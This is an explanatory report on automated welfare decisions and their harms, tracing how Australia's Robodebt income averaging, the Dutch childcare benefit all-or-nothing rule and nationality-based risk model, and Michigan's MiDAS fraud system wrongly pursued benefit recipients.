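# Automated Welfare Decisions and the Poor: Robodebt, the Dutch Childcare Benefit Scandal and Michigan's MiDAS

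## What is an automated decision, and what does it take to contest one?

Governments pay benefits to people who are out of work, ill, studying or raising children. In this report, a benefit is any payment by the state to a person under social security, unemployment insurance or childcare support. The right amount usually depends on facts that change, like last fortnight's wages or the hours a child spent in daycare, so agencies sometimes pay too much. When an agency thinks it has overpaid someone, it demands the difference back as an overpayment debt. Officials used to check payments one file at a time, but software now does much of this work. Australian law has let the head of the social security department use computer programs to make decisions since 2001, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024).

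Between 2005 and 2019, three governments relied on such software and wrongly pursued very large numbers of people. Australians came to call their government's scheme Robodebt. The Dutch tax authority treated families on childcare benefit as fraudsters. The US state of Michigan accused people on unemployment benefit of fraud through a system named MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System).

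An automated decision is a determination about a person that software makes, or that an official issues on the software's output with little or no examination. Australia's Attorney-General's Department lists, among the ways agencies use automation, a computer recommending a decision and an official signing it after "no significant analysis of the data". Australian statutes also allow software to make a decision that the law treats as an official's own. That official is usually the minister or the head of the agency, according to *Automated decision making* (2025), the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's guidance for people who commission new laws. Under either arrangement, an official's name on a decision letter is poor evidence that the official made the decision.

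Agencies don't always volunteer the information either. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. It reported in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* that only four disclosed doing so. Some of the other 19 may not have used their authority, but the reviewers found outside evidence that two of them probably had.

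### The software

The oldest and most common kind of automated decision follows fixed rules. A programmer writes instructions such as "if the applicant is over 18, approve the payment." The same facts always give the same answer, and anyone with access to the rules can trace how the software reached it. But if a rule misstates the law, the software repeats the mistake in every file it processes.

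Data matching compares records held by two bodies, such as a tax office and a benefit agency, to find discrepancies. A discrepancy is a reason to ask questions, because it may mean that a claimant under-reported their wages, or only that an employer reported a year's pay as one figure while the claimant reported it by the fortnight. Robodebt dealt with that mismatch by income averaging, which spreads income reported for a long period evenly over shorter periods, whatever the person earned in each. Before Robodebt, Australia's welfare agency found roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, ranked them by risk, and had staff investigate about 20,000 of the highest-risk ones, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a 2017 report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn.

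A risk score is a number from a statistical model that ranks people by how likely their claim is to be wrong. Many such models come from machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from patterns in past cases. If past investigators concentrated on one group, the model can learn to treat that group as suspicious in new cases, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to. The Attorney-General's Department warns that even the programmers may be unable to explain a particular result.

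Language models, a newer kind of program trained on enormous quantities of text, can read and write ordinary prose. An agency could in principle give one a claimant's whole file and get back a determination with reasons. But two people with identical files might get different answers. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* records evidence given to a parliamentary inquiry by Professor Jie Lu that generative AI can produce different content from the same input, whereas earlier machine learning gave consistent outputs.

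None of the three scandals involved a language model, and two involved no machine learning. Robodebt began as a pilot in early 2015 and ended in late 2019, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. MiDAS opened to claimants in October 2013, and the agency stopped making fraud decisions automatically in August 2015, according to a federal appeals court opinion published by FindLaw as *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*.

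| System | Place | Years | Benefit | Type of software | What a flagged person faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Australia | 2015–2019 | Income support | Data matching and fixed rules | A demand to explain old earnings, then an overpayment debt, in many cases with a 10% fee |
| Childcare benefit checks | Netherlands | 2005–2019 | Childcare benefit | Risk scores from machine learning (from 2013), alongside officials' own fraud investigations | Loss of the benefit and a demand to repay what the family had received |
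| MiDAS | Michigan, US | 2013–2015 | Unemployment benefit | Data matching and fixed rules | A fraud finding, repayment, and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment |

### From data to debt

Kristen Mendyk drew unemployment benefit in Michigan from July 2011 to March 2012. Her file later became evidence in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, where the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recounted the file's history.

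The chain starts with data, which in Mendyk's case was an employer's objection to her claim. The next stage is the flag. MiDAS could flag a claim on its own by comparing wages with claims, but the record shows that Mendyk's fraud files were opened under a staff login. The third stage is notice, in the form of a questionnaire. Only the software could generate the questionnaire, though a person could carry out every other stage of a MiDAS fraud case. The agency mailed Mendyk's to an address in Saint Charles, Michigan, where she no longer lived, and she says she never received it.

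The agency received no answer, which its rules treated as fraud, so a fraud determination followed. The status changes in her file are marked "batch", the label for steps the software took by itself, and her cases went from pending to closed within seconds, between eight in the evening and one in the morning. An agency witness maintained that an examiner had made the decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the timestamps. The agency later acknowledged that most cases between 2013 and 2015 were handled entirely without human review, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020).

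Collection followed in February 2014, when the agency sent Mendyk a statement for $32,748, made up of $9,355 in overpaid benefit, $22,702 in penalties and the rest in interest. Between May 2014 and July 2016 it took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. The last link is the appeal. Software can match, flag, write, decide and collect without human action, but an appeal begins only when the accused person starts one. Mendyk had 30 days to do so. She says she first learned of the findings in 2017, although her bankruptcy papers from December 2016 already listed the debt.

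She was partly at fault, but people who owe something also need a way to contest a decision. She conceded that she had reported her wages wrongly, which she said was a mistake, and that she was responsible for keeping her address current. In April 2017 she signed a settlement admitting the alleged fraud and agreeing to pay $6,793.70, about a fifth of what the agency had once demanded.

### How many of the people flagged are innocent?

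A false positive is someone the agency flags or penalises who did nothing wrong and owes nothing. Mendyk would not count as one. Even a system that looks accurate can produce more false positives than correct flags if few of the people it checks did anything wrong or owe anything.

Take 100,000 claimants, and suppose the agency has overpaid 2% of them. That makes 2,000 people who owe money and 98,000 who don't. Suppose the software catches 90% of the first group and wrongly flags only 5% of the second:

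- correct flags: 90% of 2,000 = 1,800
- wrong flags: 5% of 98,000 = 4,900
- innocent share of everyone flagged: 4,900 ÷ 6,700 = 73%

The agency could truthfully advertise this system as 95% accurate, since it sorts 94,900 of the 100,000 people correctly. Yet nearly three in four of the people who get a letter were not overpaid. People who were not overpaid outnumber those who were by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more letters than a high success rate among the overpaid.

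In general, if a share *p* of claimants owe money, and the software catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *w* of everyone else, then the innocent share of the people flagged is *w*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*w*(1 − *p*) + *cp*). Catching every overpaid person lowers the innocent share only from 73% to 71%, while wrongly flagging 1% of the others instead of 5% lowers it to 35%. If the agency had overpaid 20% of claimants rather than 2%, only 18% of the original software's flags would be wrong. A system tested on a batch of suspicious files can therefore do far worse when an agency uses it on all claimants.

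The harm done by 4,900 wrong flags depends on what happens next. If an official calls each person to check, most of them lose only an hour. If silence counts against them, those who don't reply can end up in debt. Only about 40% of people made contact in Robodebt's 2015 pilots, according to the report of the royal commission (an independent public inquiry) into the scheme. A law blog reprinted the report's overview as *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). If the same share replied in the invented example, and every innocent person who replied cleared their name, the other 2,940 would still end up in debt.

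### What a person needs in order to contest

To get a wrong decision changed, a person needs a notice that reaches them, reasons they can understand, access to the evidence, time, either money or help, and a reviewer with the power to change the result. Lacking any one of these can be enough to lose a good case.

Agencies and courts tend to look at whether a notice was sent, rather than whether it arrived, which is what matters to the recipient. The department sent Robodebt letters to whatever postal address or online account it still had for former claimants. These details were sometimes years out of date, and some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. In Michigan, the appeals court stressed in its opinion, available on FindLaw, that the agency had sent Mendyk and three other claimants questionnaires and notices months or years before it took any money. The court ruled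 for the two officials still in that appeal because they had broken no clearly established law, and left open whether the notices were constitutional.

Reasons need to do more than restate the outcome. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a proper statement of reasons sets out in plain English the decision, the facts found, how the decision-maker weighed the evidence, the legal power behind the decision and the ways to challenge it. MiDAS sent two notices with the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but not why it thought the claimant had misled it on purpose. Countries differ in how far the law obliges agencies to give fuller reasons.

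Access to evidence includes access to the agency's records and the claimant's own. How much it matters depends on who has the burden of proof, the duty to produce the evidence. Under the older Australian process, compliance officers could require employers to hand over pay details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to provide those details themselves, for earnings from as long as five years before, although the department's website told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business by then.

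Claimants may have little time to respond. In Michigan, they had 10 days to answer the fraud questionnaire online, or 14 on paper. A person who wins a challenge after a year may also have spent that year without part of their wages. A rule with suspensive effect prevents this by stopping collection, or a benefit cut, while a challenge is pending. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, hold off recovery during a dispute unless the law expressly allows it.

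Few people living on benefits can pay a lawyer, so help usually has to come from a legal aid office, a community organisation or an official who answers the phone. Robodebt's designers left the compliance team's number out of their letters to push people online. Australia's peak body for community services asked the Parliament of Australia inquiry for a rule that people receive support in understanding how to challenge a decision, and information about who can help them.

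In a merits review, the reviewer can replace the decision with the correct one. A remittal only sends the case back to the agency, or its software, to decide again, and the same rules applied to the same data will give the same answer. Officials inside the agency sometimes have an override, the power to set aside the software's result. In Australia's aged care program, however, human assessors enter the data and cannot override the result, according to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026). It is also not obvious how an override fits with an appeal. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's March 2026 guidance, *Automated decision making* (2026), tells people preparing new laws to consider whether a decision that an official substitutes for the computer's is open to merits review.

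Four kinds of body review these decisions. The agency itself conducts internal reviews, in which a member of its staff looks at the decision again. A tribunal is an independent body that hears appeals against agencies and, in many systems, conducts merits reviews. A court mainly considers whether the agency acted lawfully, and often orders a remittal if it did not. An ombudsman investigates complaints and recommends remedies but cannot impose them.

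An ombudsman can still get results. In August 2025, Australia's ombudsman reported that automatic decisions had cancelled people's income support without considering their circumstances, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's summary, *Automation*. The agencies accepted all seven recommendations, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025).

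Michigan's formal rules let a claimant ask the agency to redetermine the case, appeal to an administrative law judge (a hearing officer for disputes with agencies), request a rehearing, go on to an appeals commission and finally go to state court. If the claimant missed the first 30-day deadline, the decision became final. The agency accepted late appeals for good cause, but it did not mention this in its notices.

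## How did Australia's Robodebt scheme create debts that people did not owe?

Robodebt's false debts came mainly from income averaging, because the department treated a person's average fortnightly income as what they had actually earned in each fortnight. Australia pays income support by the fortnight, and pays less in fortnights when the recipient earns more. Someone who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could therefore appear to have worked all year and hidden it.

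The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, ran the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law that Human Services had to apply.

### What officials checked before 2015

Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, while employers gave the tax office a figure for the year. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, describes how staff handled mismatches before Robodebt in her overview of the scheme in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Staff investigated about 20,000 mismatches each year. A compliance officer looked through the file for an explanation, then contacted the recipient, and went to the employer only if that didn't settle the matter. Only after these steps might the department raise a debt.

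Officers occasionally averaged a person's income in those years. They usually had the recipient's agreement and other information suggesting that the average was roughly accurate, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). For instance, a recipient might confirm that they had earned a regular wage throughout.

Under Robodebt, the department treated the tax office figure as correct unless the recipient could disprove it, and it reviewed several past years at once. In January 2017 a Centrelink whistleblower reported that staff could not check the software's results against evidence a person or employer had already supplied, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

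The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from July 2010 to June 2013. From July 2015, while programmers were still building the online system, staff worked through cases by hand. They were already raising debts from averaged income when people didn't respond, so the basic error was in a rule that officials had chosen, and the software repeated it on a larger scale. After a limited release to about 1,000 recipients, the department opened the online system fully in September 2016 and began sending 20,000 notices a week, contacting as many people each week as it had once investigated in a year.

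### From a year's pay to a debt

Holmes's overview sets out the process, which ran as follows:

1. The tax office supplied the income that each employer had reported for the person, along with the period of employment. Employers did not have to be more precise about the period than naming the financial year, which runs from July to June.
2. Software compared that income with what the person had reported to Human Services. If the figures differed, the department sent a letter telling the person to go online and explain.
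3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference, or agreed with the tax office figure, the software divided the income equally among the fortnights in the employer's period.
4. Wherever the averaged income was above the amount a recipient could earn before losing benefit, the software treated part of that fortnight's payment as an overpayment.
5. The department demanded the total, in many cases with a 10% fee on top.

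People could get a debt by answering truthfully. The letter asked them to confirm an employer's name and a sum of money, and many did so because the sum was what they had earned that year. Nobody warned them that the department would then average it. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation either, so people had little to help them find the mistake.

A simplified example shows where the false debt comes from. Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year and claims no benefit. They then lose the job and receive the full benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, when they earn nothing. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 60 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $150.

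| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit received | None | Full rate |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | None, as there was no benefit | $510 |

The year's earnings come to $26,000, which is $1,000 for each of 26 fortnights. In the second half of the year, the software therefore sees a person who earned $1,000 and reported nothing:

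- income above the limit: $1,000 − $150 = $850
- supposed overpayment per fortnight: 60% of $850 = $510
- supposed debt: 13 × $510 = $6,630

The true debt is zero. With the 10% fee, the department would demand $7,293 from someone who had reported every fortnight correctly.

The result depended largely on the employment dates the employer reported. If the employer had reported that the job lasted only from July to December, the software would have divided the $26,000 by 13, assigned $2,000 to each fortnight worked and nothing to the others, and found no debt. But employers often reported the entire financial year, even for people who had worked for only part of it.

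Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount in every fortnight of the period. If someone earned $1,000 each fortnight all year but reported only $400, the software would correctly find that they were overpaid $360 each fortnight. Averaging can also miss real debts. If someone on benefit all year earns $300 every second fortnight and reports none of it, the true overpayment is $90 in each of 13 fortnights, or $1,170. But their income averages exactly $150 a fortnight, so the software finds no debt.

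People were most exposed to false debts if they moved between work and benefits during the year or if their hours varied. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written by an expert who reported to the royal commission, singles out students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. A student might work full-time from July to January and start a course in February. Averaging would attribute some of those wages to the months of study.

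Human Services had evidence of the problem before it launched the scheme. In 2014 its staff compared averaged debts with debts calculated by hand, and just over 95% of the amounts differed, the Attorney-General's Department reports. A planning document from December 2014, covering the same 866,857 records, recorded that averaging raised debts by 13.06%, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The commission, a federal body, investigated six people over the scheme.

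The online system also had faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. When it failed to match an employer's name across the two sets of records, it could count the same wages twice. The department had not tested the screens with members of the public before the launch, and the website occasionally went down. Better programming could have fixed these faults, but even a program without them would have produced the $6,630 debt.

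### Why averaging could not prove a debt

The Social Security Act 1991 based a person's entitlement on their actual income in each fortnight. The policy was to help people who earned little or nothing in a given fortnight, even if they earned more at other times of the year. Under averaging, the department treated people as though they had received money in fortnights when they hadn't, and then asked them to repay the help they had been given for those fortnights.

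The Act allowed particular forms of averaging in limited circumstances, and an official could also rely on an average if other evidence showed that it matched what the person had earned. But an official could not use the average as the only proof. Joel Townsend, the director of Monash Law Clinics, told LSJ, a law society journal, that Centrelink had to be satisfied that it had overpaid the person in a particular fortnight before it could claim money back. He said that dividing up an annual figure could not establish this.

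Officials mainly defended averaging as a "last resort", used only when a recipient had supplied nothing better, and as the best evidence available. This defence has some merit, since an agency cannot let people keep overpayments merely by ignoring its letters. But a person's failure to reply does not show what they earned in a given fortnight, and Human Services had legal power to get the real figures from employers. Better evidence was therefore available in many cases, but the department had designed the scheme to avoid the work of collecting it.

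The 10% fee had even less support. To charge it, an official had to conclude that the person had broken the law by failing to report a change in income, but Holmes found no evidence that anyone had considered the grounds for imposing it. The department also wrote to people as though they had to answer ("You need to tell us"), but it did not use any of the formal powers that would have required them to.

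### How averaging disappeared from the Cabinet proposal

The idea came from the compliance branch of Human Services, which was under pressure to carry out more reviews. In an internal paper of June 2014, its staff wrote that legislation was no barrier. They relied on a section of the Act that they had misunderstood. It permits averaging only in the circumstances it lists.

Emails published by the National Anti-Corruption Commission show why the plan was appealing. Data matching had picked out 260,000 people for the 2013–14 financial year, but the department had enough staff to review only about 30,000 of them. With automatic calculation, it could pursue the rest without asking employers for information. In November 2014 Mark Withnell, the manager responsible for this work, estimated that the plan would save nearly $1 billion over four years.

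Human Services had described the plan to Social Services at meetings that October. One Social Services official later testified that she had thought it laughable, and another that it had made him want to swear. They asked their own colleagues for advice but did not tell Human Services what they thought.

In policy advice on 7 November, David Mason, an acting director at Social Services, wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that the resulting debts could be legally wrong. He could not see how the government would defend them before a tribunal or court, particularly when Human Services could ask employers for the real figures. He also wrote that Social Services could not let such a debt "reach a tribunal", and that the plan might put people off appealing. The department's lawyers gave their advice on 18 December in a single sentence, which said that a debt calculated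 by smoothing income "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The Christmas shutdown was starting, and nobody told Human Services of these conclusions before the holiday.

Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014. He asked Human Services for ways to strengthen the integrity of welfare spending, and said in a January interview that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". That month Social Services finally raised its objections with Human Services. The paper that Morrison signed on 20 February 2015 included Social Services' advice that the plan would need a change in the law.

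By 3 March the proposal no longer contained the warning. A draft from December 2014 had mentioned an "income smoothing methodology", but officials removed any mention of averaging from the version for Cabinet. They wrote that no legislation was necessary and that the department would assess income and calculate overpayments just as before. The plan was still to conduct 866,857 reviews, and the forecast savings had barely changed. Holmes concluded that nobody closely involved could have believed that the plan had fundamentally changed. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the official who made the edits testified that one of two superiors had told him to make them. Cabinet's spending committee approved the measure on 25 March.

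Asking parliament for the change would have meant rewriting, years later, the basis on which people had received their benefits, and Holmes predicted in her overview that parliament and the public would have opposed it. She found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he never asked why the legal advice had apparently reversed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services, and that Morrison had not acted corruptly.

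### How many people, and how much money?

The government ran pilots in May and June 2015, with 1,000 people in the first phase and 1,600 in the second. Sixty percent did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. At full scale, a similar share of reviews would end in debts that were based on averaging and probably wrong. Officials drafted a briefing on the results for the head of Human Services but decided not to send it.

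As the pilots had suggested, the department often relied on averaged earnings. By 27 January 2017, it had used them to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been subject to the online system. Human Services released figures around that time indicating that about 80% of its letters had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. But people did not necessarily owe the debts that the department recorded, so the share it had wrongly accused could have been much higher than 20%.

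In early 2017 the government paused parts of the scheme, renamed it, and added a manual step before the software could apply an average. Across the three financial years from July 2017, the department still used averaging in 52% to 66% of the debts it calculated. Tribunal members had by then rejected averaging in individual cases, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman had investigated the scheme, but the department kept raising debts this way until November 2019.

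Federal Court judge Beach (2026) gives the fullest totals in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. On average, it demanded roughly $4,100 per person and recovered almost $2,000 from each person who paid.

Some of the 433,000 owed something. The settlement that Beach approved has a separate category for people whose debts, when the department recalculated them without averaging, were at least as large as the sum it had recovered. The totals therefore count people whom the government pursued on an unlawful basis, and the number who owed nothing is smaller. It is hard to establish how much smaller, because many people never produced the old payslips that would have shown whether they owed anything.

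The government announced Robodebt as part of a package meant to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly by matching employment income. The Cabinet proposal put the gross savings from the 2010–13 reviews at $1.1 billion. Officials overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. They also assumed that hundreds of thousands of unexamined mismatches would yield a lot of money, although staff had already reviewed the roughly 20,000 most promising files in each of those years.

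Automation did not remove the need for staff, because the online system worked so badly that Human Services had to bring in many temporary workers to handle enquiries. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* lists costs of $971 million across government agencies, $112 million in compensation and $30 million for the royal commission. The money recovered did little to offset these costs, because the government later refunded $746 million.

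### What the debts did to people

Human Services could collect debts without going to court. A person still on benefit had 28 days from the debt notice to arrange repayments, after which the department automatically withheld part of their income support. For former recipients, it could order the tax office or a bank to hand over money, and software generated the vast majority of those orders. Officials could also bar some debtors from leaving the country. Some people paid money they did not owe because they had no practical way to disprove the debt or could not face disputing it.

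Witnesses told the royal commission of lasting distress, anxiety and shame at an accusation they knew was wrong. Ministers made this worse by talking about fraud and honest mistakes as if they were the same. Holmes described the evidence of welfare fraud as minuscule.

Some people who received these demands died by suicide. The mothers of two young men gave evidence about their sons, and the royal commission identified a third death that appeared to have resulted from a letter sent in 2017. Human Services had learned in September 2015 that one of the men who died had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts. His record should have carried the marker staff used for vulnerable people, but it did not.

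No reliable count of such deaths exists. Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, could not supply one, and Holmes accepted that the figures would be hard to gather. A suicide seldom has a single cause, and the agency would not necessarily learn of a former recipient's death. Holmes was still confident that there had been others. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt, and the settlement he approved covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death, if the debt had materially contributed to it. By July 2017 the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, knew of at least two suicides in which relatives had said the scheme was a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

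### The Amato case

Deanna Amato, a local government employee, learned of her $2,754 debt in January 2019, when the government took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87. Centrelink had been writing to an old address. It claimed that it had overpaid her student benefit in 2012, according to Pro Bono Australia, a news outlet covering charities and community organisations. Her lawyers describe in Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) how the department had replaced the income she reported each fortnight with averaged tax office data, then added a penalty when she did not reply.

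Amato asked the Federal Court in June 2019 to decide whether this was lawful. By September the department had recalculated her debt and cut it to $1.48, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving automated systems. She continued the case even though little money was still in dispute, because a ruling on averaging would matter to everyone else with a debt like hers.

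By then the government's lawyers were reaching the same view as its critics. On 24 September the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on its most important legal questions, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had reported. Human Services had sought his opinion after another recipient sued. Social Services' lawyers had raised much the same problem in December 2014. Stuart Robert, the minister then in charge, did not learn of the opinion until 29 October. On 19 November he announced that the government would stop raising debts solely from averaged income.

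Eight days later the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reported that the government conceded it had acted unlawfully when it calculated Amato's debt by averaging, added the 10% penalty and took her tax refund. The court declared that averaged income data from the tax office could not satisfy a decision-maker that she owed a debt.

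## How did the Dutch childcare benefit system come to treat families as fraudsters?

Dutch officials treated families as fraudsters mainly because of how they handled small gaps in paperwork. If part of the evidence for a year's childcare was missing, they reclaimed that year's entire benefit, and they often took a large debt as a sign of bad faith. A self-learning computer model chose some of the applications they checked, but popular accounts tend to overstate its role, since officials were already making these demands before it existed.

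### An advance and a settlement

Parents in the Netherlands pay for daycare or a childminder, and the state refunds part of the bill if they work or study. The refund ranges from 33.3% of the cost for families on high incomes to 96% for those on low incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Parents pay the rest, known as their own contribution, and must be able to prove they paid it.

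The benefits office, a department of the tax authority, pays the benefit in advance, based on the parents' estimate of their income, and works out the correct amount after the year ends. Parents who earned more than they expected then have to repay some of the advance, even though nobody did anything wrong.

In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on new laws, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that the benefits office had to work like a machine and that exceptions would put sand in the gears, according to *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), the report of the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, a committee of MPs who questioned ministers and senior officials under oath. Until 2011 the office's computer system was so poor that staff checked claims only after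 paying them, in some cases five years later. A parent who misunderstood a rule could repeat the mistake for years before finding out.

A second parliamentary inquiry, the Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening (2024), examined fraud policy and public services more widely. Its chair, Michiel Van Nispen (2024), blamed wrong political choices for much of the misery when he presented the findings. He said Parliament had set up a mass process with little protection and left ordinary people to carry the financial risk.

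### Why a missing €300 could cost €12,000

Officials applied an all-or-nothing rule. If a parent could not prove that they had paid their full contribution, or if the childcare contract lacked a signature, officials could set the benefit for the year to zero and reclaim all of it. Suppose a family's childcare costs €15,000 a year and the state refunds 80%:

- benefit received: €12,000
- own contribution: €3,000
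- contribution the family can prove: €2,700
- missing: €300

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the family must repay €12,000, which is 40 times the missing sum. Under a proportional rule, officials would accept €14,700 of the costs and refund 80% of that, or €11,760, so the family would owe €240.

A family that really did not pay the €300 is not a false positive, because it owes something. But the other €11,760 of the demand is a penalty for a small shortfall, whether or not the family meant to cheat. Some parents didn't know they had broken a rule. Certain childcare agencies advertised "free childcare", which the rules did not allow. In August 2013 officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs, which was responsible for childcare policy, told their minister that reclaiming everything from such parents felt like a very heavy punishment.

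The law did not clearly require the benefits office's all-or-nothing approach. Van Nispen said parliament had failed to settle the meaning of Article 26 of the benefits act, which then played a part in that approach. The MPs who reported in 2020 concluded that the law did not compel officials to be so strict. The benefits office had gone to court to get its strict reading confirmed, and the highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019.

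### The search for organised fraud

In spring 2013 Dutch media reported that a gang had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The gang had claimed help with rent and health insurance rather than childcare, but the case changed how the government treated all benefits. The state secretary for finance, Frans Weekers, told benefits staff in person that he wanted a tougher approach. Prime Minister Mark Rutte chaired a new ministerial committee on fraud.

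The benefits office received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recouped the money every year by reducing wrongful payments. Its managers worked to that target until 2019. Amnesty International argues that this gave officials a reason to take as much money as possible, whether or not an accusation was correct. The all-or-nothing rule would have strengthened this incentive, since an official who found a €300 gap could reclaim €12,000.

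That summer, managers also set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a team meant to catch people who organised fraud on a large scale, such as the owners of dishonest childminding agencies. Cases began with tips from the police, municipal health inspectors or other parts of the tax authority. An inspector might report inconsistent timesheets or too many children with one childminder. Staff met every two weeks to decide what to do about the cases, relying mostly on their own experience because there was no fixed policy.

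In their search for organisers, officials stopped the benefits of all the parents at a suspect agency, sometimes in the middle of the year, before investigating any of them individually. In 2017 the national ombudsman reported that the office had treated 232 families too harshly in one such case, known as CAF 11. Weekers and his successor both testified that they had not known about the group approach at the time.

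The Ministry of Social Affairs adopted similar methods in late 2013. It wanted to push badly run childminding agencies out of business, partly by stopping the benefits of parents with faulty records so that the agencies would lose their income. In its plan, the ministry called these people "fraudulent parents" and stated that most agencies and parents had something wrong with their contracts or timesheets. When faults are this common, finding one is very weak evidence that a particular parent is cheating.

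### What the risk model did

The benefits office began using its risk classification model in 2013. The most detailed account of it is the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which the Dutch data protection regulator published in July 2020. The model worked as follows:

1. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications.
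2. The training produced a scorecard with several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the daycare centre. Each indicator was worth a number of points.
3. Every month the software scored all new applications and changes. It gave each one a risk score between 0 and 1, which was higher the more the application resembled the incorrect examples.
4. The 100 applications with the highest scores went to officials, who checked them by hand.
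5. The official looked through the data and, if necessary, contacted the parent for more information or documents. The payment could be delayed in the meantime.

Software approved nearly all the other applications without anyone looking at them. It calculated the benefit, drafted a decision and made it official in a monthly batch.

The director of the benefits office said the model was meant to catch mistakes early, so that parents would not face large repayments after the end of the year. That aim was reasonable, and a check before payment does less damage than a demand for repayment five years later. But the officials who checked an application knew only that the model had rated it risky, not why. This could easily have made them more suspicious of whatever they found.

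The training examples were another weakness, because the model could only learn what the office itself counted as an incorrect application. If staff had marked applications as incorrect because of trivial slips, the model would have learned to flag parents who made them.

At 100 applications a month, the model would have sent officials about 1,200 applications a year, in a system that served roughly 583,000 households. The true number may have been higher, because the office also told the national ombudsman that staff in principle checked every application with a score above 0.8. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines*, a set of answers to questions about its report, acknowledges that nobody knows how many people the model selected. Parents' files contained no record of their selection.

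### Citizenship as a sign of risk

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Not having it raised the risk score, although a high score required other indicators as well. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013. The regulator could confirm its use only from March 2016, because staff had not documented the model's earlier training. The office removed the indicator in October 2018, after retraining the model showed that it no longer helped to predict mistakes.

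Nationality affects eligibility for the benefit, but many foreigners are entitled to it. Citizens of other EU countries qualify if they are registered with a Dutch municipality, and people from elsewhere qualify if they have a valid residence permit. The model checked neither condition, so it raised foreigners' scores whether or not they qualified. The regulator found that this was unlawful discrimination based on nationality, and the junior finance minister endorsed its conclusions (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

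The regulator had not found enough evidence of racial discrimination, but Amnesty International calls the model racial profiling. It argues that nationality is one of the things by which people define ethnic groups, and that the indicator was based on an assumption that foreigners were more likely to cheat. The indicator is limited in what it can explain, because the model treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch. A parent who was both Dutch and Turkish got no extra points for the second nationality.

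Officials' own searches went beyond the model's indicator. When staff investigated a childcare agency, they routinely requested its customers' first and second nationalities, on the theory that a group from the same background might be organising fraud together. They ran 213 searches that included nationality between May 2018 and February 2019 alone. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found no evidence that this information had ever helped a fraud investigation. Amnesty also reports that officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". People from the Dutch Caribbean are Dutch citizens, so the model's indicator would not have counted against them.

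In two cases from 2014, staff searched for everyone of one nationality. The first began with a tip about 120 to 150 people whose tax returns contained false deductions for gifts. Someone had filed the returns from one internet address linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam, and investigators suspected this person was exploiting Ghanaians. Staff then pulled the records of all 6,047 people with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for childcare benefit. They found no clear link between nationality and abuse. Amnesty describes this as an investigation of all 6,047, but the regulator documented only the data search. The tax authority denied taking further steps against Ghanaian applicants, and the regulator could not verify the denial.

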